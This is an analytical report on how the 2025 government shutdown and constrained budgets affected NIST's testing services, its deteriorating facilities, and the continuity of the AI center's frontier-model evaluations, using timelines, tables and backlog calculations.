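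## What the 2025 shutdown did to federal testing services

NIST stopped testing face recognition software for all 42 days of the funding lapse in autumn 2025, but it kept reviewing encryption products and maintaining official time. The effects on services at other agencies varied just as much. Whether a service continued depended mostly on whether it had money outside its annual appropriation and whether stopping it would have endangered people or property.

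| Service | What happened in the lapse | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Face and iris recognition tests (NIST) | Stopped | No other money or exception |
| Encryption validation (NIST) | Reviews continued, but fee processing stopped | Reviewers were excepted and billing staff were not |
| Laboratory accreditation (NIST) | Continued | Money from outside annual appropriations |
| Official time and the vulnerability database (NIST) | Continued | Protection of life and property |
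| Approval of radio equipment (Federal Communications Commission) | Stopped | No other money or exception |
| Oversight of nuclear weapons laboratories (Department of Energy) | Continued until October 20, then mostly stopped | Leftover money ran down |

### Face recognition tests

NIST's face recognition tests are the closest precedent for government testing of frontier AI. Companies send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies have never seen and publishes a ranking. *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) describes the tests as independent, free and "black box", meaning that NIST measures the software's performance without inspecting how it works. The main ranking is for software that judges whether two photographs show the same person. It covers more than 350 algorithms, according to *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with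 updated algorithm* in the trade publication Biometric Update.

When the lapse began on October 1, NIST suspended these tests along with its tests of face image analysis and iris recognition. It processed no submissions and answered no questions during the lapse, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*. Companies could still submit NIST's web forms, but a banner on its *Face Technology Evaluations* page warned that nobody would respond. Vendors plan product launches and sales campaigns around the results, so they can lose business if results are delayed. Nobody seems to have published how many vendors were waiting.

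The tests had reopened only three weeks before the lapse. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reports that NIST had closed them from early August to September 8 to update its computer systems. Companies could use the tests on only 23 of the roughly 100 days from early August to the end of the lapse.

NIST's submission rules made some of the lost time hard to recover. In the main face recognition tests, a company may submit one algorithm every four months, counted from its last submission. A company that became eligible on October 1 but had to wait until November 13 to submit couldn't submit again until March 13, instead of February 1, unless NIST changed the rule.

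Testing resumed fairly quickly after the shutdown. The identity company Entrust submitted an algorithm in December and had a result by January 23, less than eight weeks later. Biometric Update (2026) reported that the algorithm ranked 178th in one category, where its predecessor had ranked 289th. But one December submission doesn't show when NIST finished the work that had been waiting since the autumn.

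NIST's planned closures of its iris tests add up to more time than the shutdown. According to NIST's *IREX 10* page, its iris identification test was scheduled to close again from October 30 to November 30, 2026. Together with the closure in the summer of 2025, that comes to about 66 days, compared with 42 for the shutdown. However, vendors can plan around an announced closure, and NIST uses the time to improve the test.

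If the iris test reopened on schedule, a lapse on December 12 would shut it again after 12 days. The timing would be especially bad because NIST also planned to reset every participant's four-month clock at the reopening, which would presumably let them all submit at once.

A company can sell face recognition software without a NIST result, so the shutdown delayed information for buyers but did not keep products off the market. Frontier AI companies can also sell their models without a NIST result.

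### Encryption products

Federal agencies that buy encryption need products that NIST has validated. Accredited private laboratories test each product and send their reports to a review program that NIST runs jointly with Canada. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from the testing company Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) estimates that the program had about 15 people and that laboratory testing took two to four months.

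NIST stopped validation completely in the October 2013 shutdown, according to Paley's *NIST and the Federal Shutdown* (2013). Private laboratories could continue testing in a shutdown of that kind, but they had nobody to send their reports to. Corsec, a consulting company, warned customers in *U.S. Government Shutdown Impacts FIPS Validations* that the queue would not shrink and might grow.

NIST did better in 2025. Lawlor reports that it kept its reviewers at work but sent home administrative staff, including those who handled fees. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, a submission that owes a fee can't move to the next stage until NIST's billing office receives the payment. Products whose makers had already paid could therefore go through review, but new ones had to wait for a payment to clear.

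The program was already badly behind before the shutdown. On September 24, 2025, 236 products were in NIST's process and another 243 were in laboratory testing. Products typically spent 13 to 15 months in the queue, and NIST had issued only seven validations in August and September. At that pace, a complete 42-day stop would have delayed only about five validations.

NIST had planned to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025, partly by reviewing only selected parts of simpler products. In January 2026, CyberScoop reported a backlog of about six months, so NIST appears to have roughly met its target despite the shutdown. The new review method probably had a much larger effect on waiting times than the shutdown did.

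### Calibration and NIST's other services

It is less clear how much calibration NIST did during the lapse. Customers pay for calibrations, which could have made the work exempt. But calibration also needs open, staffed laboratories, and most of NIST's research laboratories had closed. NIST does not appear to have published a count of delayed orders.

Most factories would not have noticed a short interruption, because they use private calibration laboratories. Those laboratories depend on NIST to check their reference instruments. If each sends an instrument to NIST once a year, and the dates are spread evenly, a 42-day closure would affect about 12 percent of them. An instrument doesn't become inaccurate on the day its certificate expires, so many laboratories could have waited, though waiting would have been harder for those whose contracts require a current certificate.

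NIST's accreditation of private testing laboratories continued because it had money from outside annual appropriations. The vulnerability database continued as excepted work. The Department of Commerce (2019) had also planned to maintain the database and the national timing system during an earlier lapse. These services are more urgent than a ranking of face recognition software because companies need to know about software flaws as attackers find them, and communications networks need accurate time every day.

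Some users of smaller services had less than nine hours' warning before the shutdown. NIST hosts tools that check whether health software formats its reports correctly for a national health survey and for cancer registries. On the afternoon of September 30, a NIST computer scientist told users that the tools might be unavailable and that staff wouldn't be able to answer questions (McCaffrey, 2025, *NOTICE*). He had not been told whether the servers would stay on.

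Whether a service continued during the shutdown could depend more on its funding source than on its purpose. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services kept collecting fingerprints for immigration applications, a service funded mostly by fees. But it shut down E-Verify, the system employers use to check whether someone may work in the country, because E-Verify depends on annual appropriations.

### Radio equipment

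The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorize most phones, cameras and other devices that transmit radio signals before companies can sell them in the United States. Private laboratories test the devices, and private certification bodies review most applications. But an approval takes effect only when the certification body enters it in an FCC database.

The FCC stopped authorizing equipment and, Bloomberg Tax reported, planned to furlough 88 percent of its staff. *Wireless Roundup (October 2025)*, a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, notes that some spectrum auction work and subsidy payments continued with minimal staff. In *FCC Shutdown* (2025), the private test laboratory CKC told customers it would keep testing equipment and preparing applications. Laboratories could therefore finish nearly all the work on a product but could not get it approved.

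The FCC kept the database off until after the 2025 lapse, though it may have had more choice than the closure suggested. In the previous shutdown, it turned the same database off on January 3, 2019, and back on 15 days later, while the shutdown was still going on. Next TV's *FCC is Again Accepting Most Device Certifications* reports that the agency restored it after reviewing its legal authority and contracts.

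The delays affected consumers within weeks. Leica launched its M EV1 camera elsewhere but couldn't sell it in the United States without FCC approval, according to Digital Camera World's *The US government shutdown is preventing new camera launches*. The day after the shutdown ended, Bloomberg Government's *Government Shutdown Delays a New Two-Day Battery Life Smartphone* (2025) reported that the Chinese company OnePlus had the same problem with its new flagship phone.

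Reopening took the FCC several more days. Its equipment authorization websites came back briefly, then went offline again, and the agency didn't expect to restore them until November 18, according to CKC's *FCC Server Outage*. If they returned that day, the outage lasted 48 days, six more than the funding lapse. In *Additional Guidance Ahead of Resumption of Operations and Extension of Filing Deadlines* (2025), the FCC told companies to expect complications from an "exceptionally large" number of filings. It extended deadlines and asked companies to hold back non-urgent filings.

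Android Authority's *OnePlus 15 just cleared the biggest roadblock to US availability* (2025) found from FCC records that OnePlus got its approval on November 25, 13 days after the shutdown ended. One prominent phone is weak evidence of how long the whole backlog lasted, but it does show that delays in approvals continued after the FCC reopened.

Because FCC approval is compulsory, manufacturers bore much of the cost of the delay and had good reason to complain. A lapse in voluntary AI testing would put less pressure on Congress, because AI companies could release their models without it.

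### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, stayed open for the first 19 days of the lapse on the money it had left. On October 2, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the money would last eight more days. On October 10 the agency still hadn't furloughed anyone, according to Nuclear Newswire's *NNSA to use essential—but unpaid—workers to keep weapons stockpile safe* (2025), and it declined to say when the money would run out.

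On October 20, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) furloughed 1,400 employees and kept about 400 at work without pay. These were the first furloughs in the agency's 25-year history, as Wright noted in Nuclear Newswire's *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025). Some Democrats in Congress asked why the agency had not avoided furloughs as it had in every earlier shutdown.

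The weapons laboratories, which contractors run, stayed open during the furloughs. A spokesperson for Los Alamos said the laboratory had enough money to continue. But at the federal offices that oversee Los Alamos and Sandia, about 150 people went home and seven stayed at each site, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 27, 2025* (2025). Scientists could presumably continue approved work, but anything that needed a federal decision would have been harder to move forward.

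Funding for contractors was also limited. Wright said that more than 3,000 contractors at the Nevada test site would be paid at least through the end of October, and the shutdown lasted 12 days beyond that. Contractors can't assume that Congress will give them back pay. Zhang notes that only some received it after the 2019 shutdown.

Carryover funds kept the NNSA working normally for almost three weeks, longer than most past shutdowns lasted. But Wright's estimate was off by about ten days, even though his department had direct access to the accounts. An AI testing team that plans to operate on carryover funds should set its stopping date conservatively.

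### The layoffs

The administration also used the lapse to order permanent layoffs. In its September memo, OMB (2025) told agencies to send layoff notices to everyone in an affected program, including people doing excepted work. Once Congress passed a budget, agencies were to keep only as many employees as they needed for duties required by law.

On October 10 the administration told a court that it was laying off 4,100 to 4,200 people across the government. Scientific American's *Government Shutdown Leaves Scientists in Limbo* (2025) called the layoffs unprecedented during a shutdown. Earlier administrations had furloughed people and brought them back.

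Axios reported that OMB put the Commerce Department's layoffs at about 600 in a court filing, while a Commerce official gave a figure closer to 440 and couldn't explain the difference. Fewer than 40 were at NIST. The NIST layoffs affected the program that helps small manufacturers and the Baldrige program, which promotes good management in companies. The President had already proposed eliminating both programs, and neither tests AI models.

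A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs in October. Section 120 of the law that ended the shutdown, printed in the Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2026* (2025), then voided every layoff that an executive agency had ordered since October 1. Employees returned to the status they had on September 30, with back pay, and agencies had five days to notify them. The law also barred new layoffs through January 30, 2026, regardless of how the positions were funded.

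The layoffs therefore did little direct damage to NIST's testing. They may have encouraged some people to look for other jobs, but most of the staff who left NIST that year had already gone.

### Lost work and the cost of restarting

There is no official estimate of how much testing the government lost. The best-known official figures cover the whole economy. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, estimated that the shutdown eliminated about 60,000 jobs outside government (Casper, 2025, *FCC Braces for Backlog After 6 Week Shutdown*). Casper also reported that some economic indicators for October would never appear, because the government hadn't collected the data.

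NIST lost roughly 200 person-years of work in the shutdown, assuming it had about 2,900 employees and kept 1,183 at work. About 1,700 people would each have missed 29 working days, or nearly 50,000 days in total. With the higher staff count in Commerce's plan, the loss would be about 260 person-years. Taxpayers still paid for this time, because furloughed employees received back pay.

The shutdown caused a large loss of work, but staff departures from NIST in 2025 caused a larger one. More than 700 people left, and if NIST doesn't replace them, it will lose more than 700 person-years of work every year.

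Some testing is also easier to postpone than other government work. NIST can run a face recognition algorithm in December on the same photographs it would have used in October, and the ranking will be just as useful to most buyers. Government economists, however, can't go back and survey October's prices. Delay is also a problem for a test meant to influence the release of an AI model, because the test loses much of its value once the model is released.

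To restart, staff must restore computer systems, answer six weeks of messages and decide which submissions to take first. Casper reported that Commerce employees were due to receive back pay on November 19, a week after the shutdown ended, so many returned to work before they had been paid. New employees could face a longer wait because the government centers that issue identity cards had warned of closures and limited service. Someone without a card may not be able to enter a federal laboratory or use its computers.

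### Why NIST stayed open in early 2026

NIST stayed open during the two shutdowns of early 2026 because it had a full-year appropriation, which arrived only a week before the temporary funding ran out. Without that appropriation, NIST would have closed again on January 31, less than three months after it reopened.

The Homeland Security shutdown lasted about 75 days, longer than the one in autumn, but NIST's face recognition tests continued. In March, in the middle of the shutdown, NIST published new results with submissions from two new developers and half a dozen returning ones, according to Biometric Update. The tests may well have some connection to the department that lost its funding, since the name of Homeland Security's own biometrics office appears beside NIST's on Grother's slides.

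### Encryption validation in another lapse

Another lapse would come at an awkward time for encryption. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged a faster move to those standards on the most sensitive government networks, according to The Record.

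A lapse could slow the switch to the newer algorithms in federal agencies, which need validated products. Vendors were already adding the new algorithms to products in autumn 2025, according to Lawlor, but the changed products still need validation. Agencies may also have fewer products to choose from than a year ago, because all certificates under the previous version of the standard were due to expire on September 22, 2026. A lapse wouldn't make existing products less secure or stop private companies from switching to the newer algorithms.

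If NIST repeats its 2025 arrangements, reviewers will keep working on submissions whose fees have cleared, and new submissions that owe a fee will wait. A six-week lapse would then add up to six weeks to a process that already takes many months. That would be a nuisance for most vendors, but it would be more serious if NIST withdrew its approval of a weak algorithm, because many vendors would have to submit changed products at once and all of them would wait at the billing stage.

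NIST could avoid most of this by keeping one or two billing employees at work. Its lawyers would need a legal basis for doing so, and the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat makes it harder to argue that billing protects life or property. A better argument might be that the reviewers can't do their excepted work without billing. NIST could also check whether validation fees can pay the billing staff, which would make their work exempt.

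Vendors and laboratories have a simpler option. A laboratory with a finished report can submit it now and try to get the fee to NIST by the end of Friday, December 11.

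## Keeping laboratories in working order on flat budgets

In FY2026 NIST had about $71 million to repair its buildings and a list of urgent repairs that would cost $678 million. The backlog is much older than the 2025 shutdown and is due more to how little money Congress provides than to how late the money comes. Poor buildings have held back NIST's measurement work, but they matter much less to the AI center, which rents its computing power.

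### How repairs fall behind

NIST pays for building work from its construction account and for most of its scientists from its research account, so a manager short of salary money can't cancel a roof repair to cover the gap. The White House and Congress choose between salaries and repairs earlier, when they divide NIST's total budget. Repairs are easier to postpone, because an old roof will usually last another winter, while a missed payroll causes trouble within two weeks. For FY2021, Congress raised NIST's research budget by 5 percent and cut its construction budget by a third, to $80 million, according to *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) from the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science.

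NIST has also used construction money to help pay for general administration. It began charging a levy on construction spending in 2012, and by FY2021 it had raised the rate from 1 percent to 4.5 percent. Routine upkeep, such as inspections and small fixes, takes a growing share too. In FY2022 it took $56.3 million of the $80 million, which left $23.7 million for larger repairs. In one passage the National Academies mistakenly give the remainder as $33.7 million and conclude that NIST had 25 percent less for repairs than in 2002, after inflation. With the correct remainder, the drop is 47 percent.

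A late budget makes planning harder. Under the current CR, NIST can spend on its buildings at the FY2026 rate of $128 million a year, but the President and the House both want to return to $87.8 million. If a CR runs through March 31, NIST would have about $64 million by then, and after upkeep it could put about $35 million into repairs. If Congress then chose the lower figure, NIST would have only about $31 million for repairs for the whole year, less than it might already have spent. A careful manager would therefore put off the big contracts until spring.

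The ban on new starts under a CR also hinders the largest projects. NIST repaired roofs and chillers in FY2026, so it can continue that work under a CR. A new building, or the complete renovation of an old one, would be harder to justify under the ban because NIST last received money for that kind of work in 2018.

Builders also hold their prices for only a limited time. If a bid expires while an agency waits for its budget, the agency has to ask for a new one, which may be higher. GAO's *Prison Construction* (2008) examined three federal prisons that needed almost $278 million more than the first estimates, an increase of 62 percent. Officials told GAO that they had lost time choosing sites and waiting for money, and that steel prices had meanwhile risen by about 60 percent. Late funding was therefore only part of the explanation, but inflation during the delays was much higher than the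 ordinary rate the Bureau of Prisons had planned for.

### The 2023 assessment

In its FY2021 appropriations, Congress asked for an independent study of NIST's campuses. A National Academies committee met 12 times over 18 months, MeriTalk reported. Its dozen members toured the laboratories in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, interviewed staff, and reviewed NIST's own project plans and cost estimates.

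A National Academies committee found that 63 percent of NIST's research buildings and 69 percent of its other buildings fell short of the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. Staff typically reported that the state of the buildings made them about 20 percent less efficient, with a range from 10 to 40 percent. If 1,000 researchers each lost a fifth of their time, NIST would lose 200 person-years of work every year, roughly what it lost in the 2025 shutdown.

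The 20 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from people who would benefit from better laboratories, in a study that NIST sponsored, and nobody seems to have timed the lost work. The individual cases are more convincing. In Boulder, a leaking roof disabled an electron microscope for six months. Unnoticed corrosion later started a fire that destroyed it, and the National Academies put the cost of a new one at $2.5 million. In another laboratory, static from dry winter air stopped a critical instrument from working between October and March. Customers who needed reference gases to comply with pollution rules could wait up to six months.

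The committee found no evidence that NIST's facilities office had managed its money badly, and instead blamed more than 20 years of inadequate funding. In 2020, NIST's outside advisory committee had complained of inefficient federal purchasing and "an unstable and unpredictable funding stream" as well as inadequate funding. So late budgets probably did some damage, but NIST's buildings would still have decayed if budgets of the same size had arrived on time.

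The committee endorsed a recovery plan of about 12 years. Each year NIST would need $120 million to $150 million for maintenance and repairs, and another $300 million to $400 million for major renovations and new buildings. The annual total, $420 million to $550 million in 2022 prices, was about five to seven times what NIST was then getting for its own campuses.

### What has happened since

Congress has come close to the maintenance target once and hasn't funded the rest. In *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness* (2026), Anita Vanek, NIST's acting head of management resources, described the $128 million for FY2026 as in line with the recommended amount for maintenance. But $128 million is within the recommended range only if one ignores inflation, since at 3 percent a year, $120 million in 2022 is about $135 million in 2026. NIST got nothing for major renovations.

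Congress added the increase after the President asked for another year at $87.8 million. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, the extra $40 million was meant to repair and upgrade major research facilities, including some in Gaithersburg. The money became available only in late January, with the full-year law. In late March, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan for the year, according to Gates and Szakal.

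Outside scientists keep finding the same problems. *Decaying Facilities Threaten NIST's Physics Labs, Panel Finds* (Taylor, 2024) reported that the physics laboratories in Boulder needed hundreds of millions of dollars of work. Another panel visited Gaithersburg in September 2025, three weeks before the shutdown, and had to skip part of its tour because of a flood. Temporary cooling systems couldn't cope with the heat. The panel's report, *An Assessment of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (National Academies, 2026), described some laboratories as unsafe because of water damage and inadequate electrical supply.

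The panel also reported that the shutdown, which began after its visit, delayed calibrations for government and industry and forced staff to turn off equipment and stop experiments. It didn't say how many orders were late.

### How long the backlog would take to clear

Gates and Szakal put the recurring annual costs in the construction account at about $57 million, and NIST has to cover those before it can reduce the backlog:

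years to clear = backlog ÷ (construction account − recurring costs)

After upkeep, an account of $87.8 million leaves $30.8 million for repairs, and one of $128 million leaves $71 million. A 46 percent increase in the account therefore more than doubles what NIST can spend on the backlog. Vanek puts upkeep slightly lower, at $53 million, which leaves $34 million and $75 million for repairs.

Estimates of the backlog vary. Vanek's $678 million covers only a first group of essential projects, so it doesn't show that the backlog has shrunk from the $834 million usually cited in 2023. Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023) described the $834 million as the cost of returning the buildings to their original condition. Kent Rochford, a member of the committee, gave the same number for deferred maintenance in Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages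 are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*. Yet the committee's own report also gives a backlog of $1.5 billion.

| Backlog | With $87.8 million a year in the account | With $128 million a year in the account |
|---|---|---|
| $678 million (most urgent projects, 2026) | 22 years | 10 years |
| $834 million (return to original condition, 2023) | 27 years | 12 years |
| $1.5 billion (all deferred maintenance and repair, 2022 prices) | 49 years | 21 years |

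These are best cases, because they assume prices stay the same and nothing else breaks. If construction prices rise by 3 percent a year and the budget doesn't, the $678 million list would take about 11 years at the higher budget and 37 at the lower one. At the lower budget, NIST would never finish the $1.5 billion list, since inflation alone would add $45 million in the first year, more than the $30.8 million available.

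New wear and tear is a bigger problem than inflation. NIST's facilities office estimated in 2022 that routine maintenance and repair required $115 million a year, about twice what NIST spends on recurring costs now. If that estimate is right, the backlog would grow by about $27 million a year on a budget of $87.8 million. A budget of $128 million would reduce it by only $13 million a year, and clearing the most urgent list at that rate would take 52 years.

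The FY2027 request returns to the lower budget. Gates and Szakal list $53.8 million for annual operating costs. The small projects they list, which cover building controls, heating and cooling, elevators, roofs, fire safety and emergency repairs, would use nearly all of the other $34 million. NIST would have almost nothing left for any other project.

### Earmarked construction money

NIST's construction account received $385.9 million in FY2026, 92 percent of the recommended minimum. But Congress earmarked $257.9 million of that for buildings that belong to other organizations. The remaining $128 million, for NIST's own campuses, was 30 percent of the minimum.

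The same thing happened in FY2022, while the committee was at work. Congress put $206 million into the account and directed $126 million of it to seven outside projects. That left NIST with $80 million, the same as the year before.

In recent years, these outside projects probably have not come at the expense of NIST's buildings, although the committee argued that they did. Construction earmarks fell from $80.2 million in FY2024 to zero in FY2025, but NIST's own share stayed at $87.8 million. Both rose in FY2026. The House bill for FY2027 has no construction earmarks, yet it would cut NIST's share back to $87.8 million. Abolishing earmarks would make the budget easier to read, but there is little reason to think that Congress would give the savings to NIST.

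### Failures in Boulder and Gaithersburg

The Boulder campus lost electricity on December 17, 2025, when high winds damaged power lines and led to precautionary shutoffs because of wildfire risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *NIST warns of potential inaccuracies on Boulder time servers after power failure*. A backup generator ran for two days and then failed, but batteries kept the clocks running. The laboratory that keeps official time had no outside or generator power for about two hours, until staff started a reserve diesel generator, according to Jeff Sherman of NIST in *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025).

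NIST's time signal drifted by up to five microseconds (millionths of a second), thousands of times its normal error, before staff corrected it on December 21. Most people couldn't have noticed, because time sent over the public internet is typically uncertain by about a thousandth of a second. Sherman concluded in *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site* (2025) that internet users were unaffected. But in *NIST station missing data* (2025), Patla apologized to scientific users in a network of satellite navigation stations for two days of missing data, and warned that measurements from those days did not represent NIST's official time.

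None of these accounts gives a late budget or neglected maintenance as a cause, and a windstorm could have cut the power to a new building too. But Boulder loses power often, about once a month at the time of the National Academies' 2023 study, *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission*. According to the study, researchers there lost tens of thousands of hours to outages between August 2019 and April 2020. Vanek's wildfire plan for the campus includes better backup power.

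A less dramatic failure in Gaithersburg produced a much larger error. All the internet time servers there depended on one atomic clock with no substitute. *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the clock failed on December 6 and the time jumped by about 10 milliseconds. That is 2,000 times the Boulder error and large enough to matter over the internet. The panel that visited Gaithersburg in 2025 was similarly worried about outdated equipment elsewhere, and about services that only one employee knows how to perform.

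NIST's research reactor has had a far longer interruption. Regulators allowed it to restart in 2023, but NIST shut it down again the next year to remove more fuel debris. Staff then found corrosion and faulty welds in a shielding plug, and making new parts delayed the restart. In March, the same NIST slides listed summer 2026 as the date for resuming experiments, with just enough licensed operators to run around the clock. Budget cuts had also closed five of the instruments. Money for the building alone would not have brought the reactor back sooner, because repairs and staffing also limited it.

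### What AI testing needs from NIST's buildings

AI evaluations need many specialized chips, which the center gets from outside, but they don't need a vibration-free floor or steady humidity. When the center, then called CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, it ran the model on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, so a leaking roof in Gaithersburg would not have interrupted the test.

The center has tried to make this arrangement more dependable. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), a February notice to possible suppliers, sought a company to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. The supplier would have to make new models available within a few business days, provide reliable service, and retain none of the center's data. It would also have to expand capacity quickly without making the center reserve it all in advance, which suits a program funded in installments.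 The notice was only market research, but according to Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, NIST expected to award a contract by the end of June.

Developers of unreleased American models rarely let the weights leave their own systems, so most of the computing for the center's tests of these models presumably happens on machines that the developers own or rent. The center runs these tests under agreements like the ones it signed with three companies in May 2026, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

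Much of the specialized chemistry and biology work is also done outside NIST. A federal notice, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, describes one-year agreements with several suppliers. Each agreement can be extended up to four times, and the government orders work as needed. The supplier could also provide a laboratory if a test requires one.

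The center still needs offices and a network, and the network may be its weakest point. Shortly before the 2023 study, NIST made its facilities office responsible for the agency's network, which had its own maintenance backlog, but gave the office no extra money. If the center's staff reach their rented computers through this network, neglecting it could stop their tests, even if neglecting the laboratories would not.

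Secure rooms for classified testing are the other exception. NIST's published repair plans for FY2026 and FY2027 don't mention any for AI. With a repair budget of $87.8 million a year, a new one would have to take money from other projects, such as roof or elevator work, which is another reason to borrow space from an agency on the center's taskforce.

Buying its own computers would make the center more dependent on NIST's buildings. The 2023 committee found that the utility plants on both campuses had no reserve capacity, and that the one in Gaithersburg couldn't supply backup power to laboratories. A large cluster of AI chips needs a lot of electricity and cooling. The center would have to wait for the plant's renovation, which NIST began planning to pay for in FY2026, or compete for cooling with laboratories that are already too hot.

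However, the center has to keep paying for rented cloud computing out of its own small research budget. A server that NIST bought in a well-funded year would still be there during a CR, though it would be little use to furloughed staff during a lapse.

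## Judging whether frontier AI testing can be sustained

NIST's AI center has published reports on frontier models under short-term CRs, a full-year CR and a regular appropriation, but none during a funding lapse. It has published none since July 23, 2026, and that gap began while NIST had its full budget for the year. Late budgets are one of several things that can interrupt testing.

### The center's record since 2024

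| Date | Event | NIST's funding |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Full-year appropriation |
| Nov 2024 | Report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Britain | CR |
| Dec 2024 | Report on OpenAI's o1, with Britain | CR |
| Feb 2025 | First director, Elizabeth Kelly, leaves; agreement with the company Scale AI | CR |
| Sep 30, 2025 | Report on DeepSeek's models | Full-year CR |
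| Oct 1 – Nov 11, 2025 | No reports | Lapse |
| Dec 12, 2025 | Report on Kimi K2 Thinking | CR |
| Apr 2026 | White House removes Collin Burns after four days as director; Chris Fall replaces him | Full-year appropriation |
| May 2026 | Report on DeepSeek V4 Pro; agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Full-year appropriation |
| Jun 2026 | Officials reportedly tell the center to stop publishing reports | Full-year appropriation |
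| Jul 2026 | Reports on GLM-5.2 and, with Britain, Kimi K3; Fall resigns | Full-year appropriation |
| Oct 28, 2026 | Scale AI publishes a chemistry test it developed with the center | CR |
| Nov 24, 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps its users | CR |

The two joint tests with Britain in 2024 took place before the companies released the models, and NIST still lists both tests. The agreements that gave the center access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models date from August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*.

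Of the seven reports on particular models, three came out under short-term CRs, which covered 305 days between October 1, 2024, and December 7, 2026. Another three came out during the 251 days of full-year funding in 2026. The rate was about one report every 100 days under CRs and one every 84 days under full-year funding. With so few reports, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Published reports are also a poor measure of how much testing the center does. The Miami Herald reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Only five of the seven reports had been published by then. Some reports cover several models, but most of the center's work evidently stays private.

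Even a report's cover date can be misleading. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8 on its cover, but it gives the developer's market value as of July 17, so the public version was finished at least nine days after the cover date.

### What the center did during the 2025 lapse

There is no public account of the center's work between October 1 and November 12, 2025. The shutdown plan let it continue "certain activities" with outside money, but nobody has said which ones. NIST's face recognition tests, the closest precedent, stopped completely.

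The center published its DeepSeek report the day before the lapse. Its next report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on November 6, six days before the lapse ended. CAISI dates that evaluation only to "November 2025". Staff could have done the whole evaluation in the 19 days of November that remained once the government reopened, or a small team could have started earlier with other funding. Either way, the lapse delayed this evaluation by at most six days.

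Other companies released models during the shutdown. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 on October 15, and the Chinese company MiniMax released M2 on October 27. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, the day the president signed the funding law.

Two larger releases followed soon afterward: Google's Gemini 3 on November 18 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. A thorough pre-release test of either model would have had to begin during the lapse. If the lapse seriously harmed frontier testing, the harm was probably to this confidential work, which the center would not have published anyway.

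### The argument that budget interruptions endanger testing

The argument has four premises:

1. Tests must follow release dates.
2. Releases do not wait for Congress.
3. Test methods go stale quickly.
4. Skilled staff leave when their work is unstable.

Timing matters most for tests that could change a release. A company can still add safeguards before it releases a model, or withhold weights it hasn't yet published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The center and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before that deadline. If a six-week lapse had begun on July 16, the center couldn't have contributed until late August, a month after the weights were due.

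Other tests can wait longer. Much of the center's published work compares Chinese models with American ones, and these comparisons are still useful a few weeks late, though they do become outdated. In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It later estimated that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of an American model released in February. A six-week delay is about a third of that four-month gap.

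The easiest claim to check is that developers don't wait for Congress before releasing models, and the releases of autumn 2025 confirm it. A six-week funding lapse can also last longer than a model's lead. GLM-5.2 was probably the open-weight model most capable of cyberattack when it came out on June 16, 2026, but 30 days later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which outperformed it. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent.

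The center's reports show how quickly tests become outdated. In December 2025, it scored Kimi K2 Thinking on the cyberattack tests Cybench and CVE-Bench and the knowledge tests MMLU-Pro and MMMLU. Seven months later, it listed all four as "historical". It kept a mathematics test, OTIS-AIME 2025, that by then barely distinguished the models. Scores in the center's table ranged from 58 to 92 percent in December, but in July all five models scored at least 97 percent.

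Companies can also train models on public tests, deliberately or not. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test that the center wrote, they scored 42 and 78. The tasks differ, so training on public questions may not fully explain the wider gap on PortBench, but a buyer who saw only the public test would have thought the two models were much closer than they were.

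New tests take a long time to make, however. Scale AI's DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test published in October 2026, came out of an agreement announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A six-week lapse is a small part of those 20 months, so it does more damage to the use of tests than to their development, unless it comes just as an old test is failing and its replacement is almost ready.

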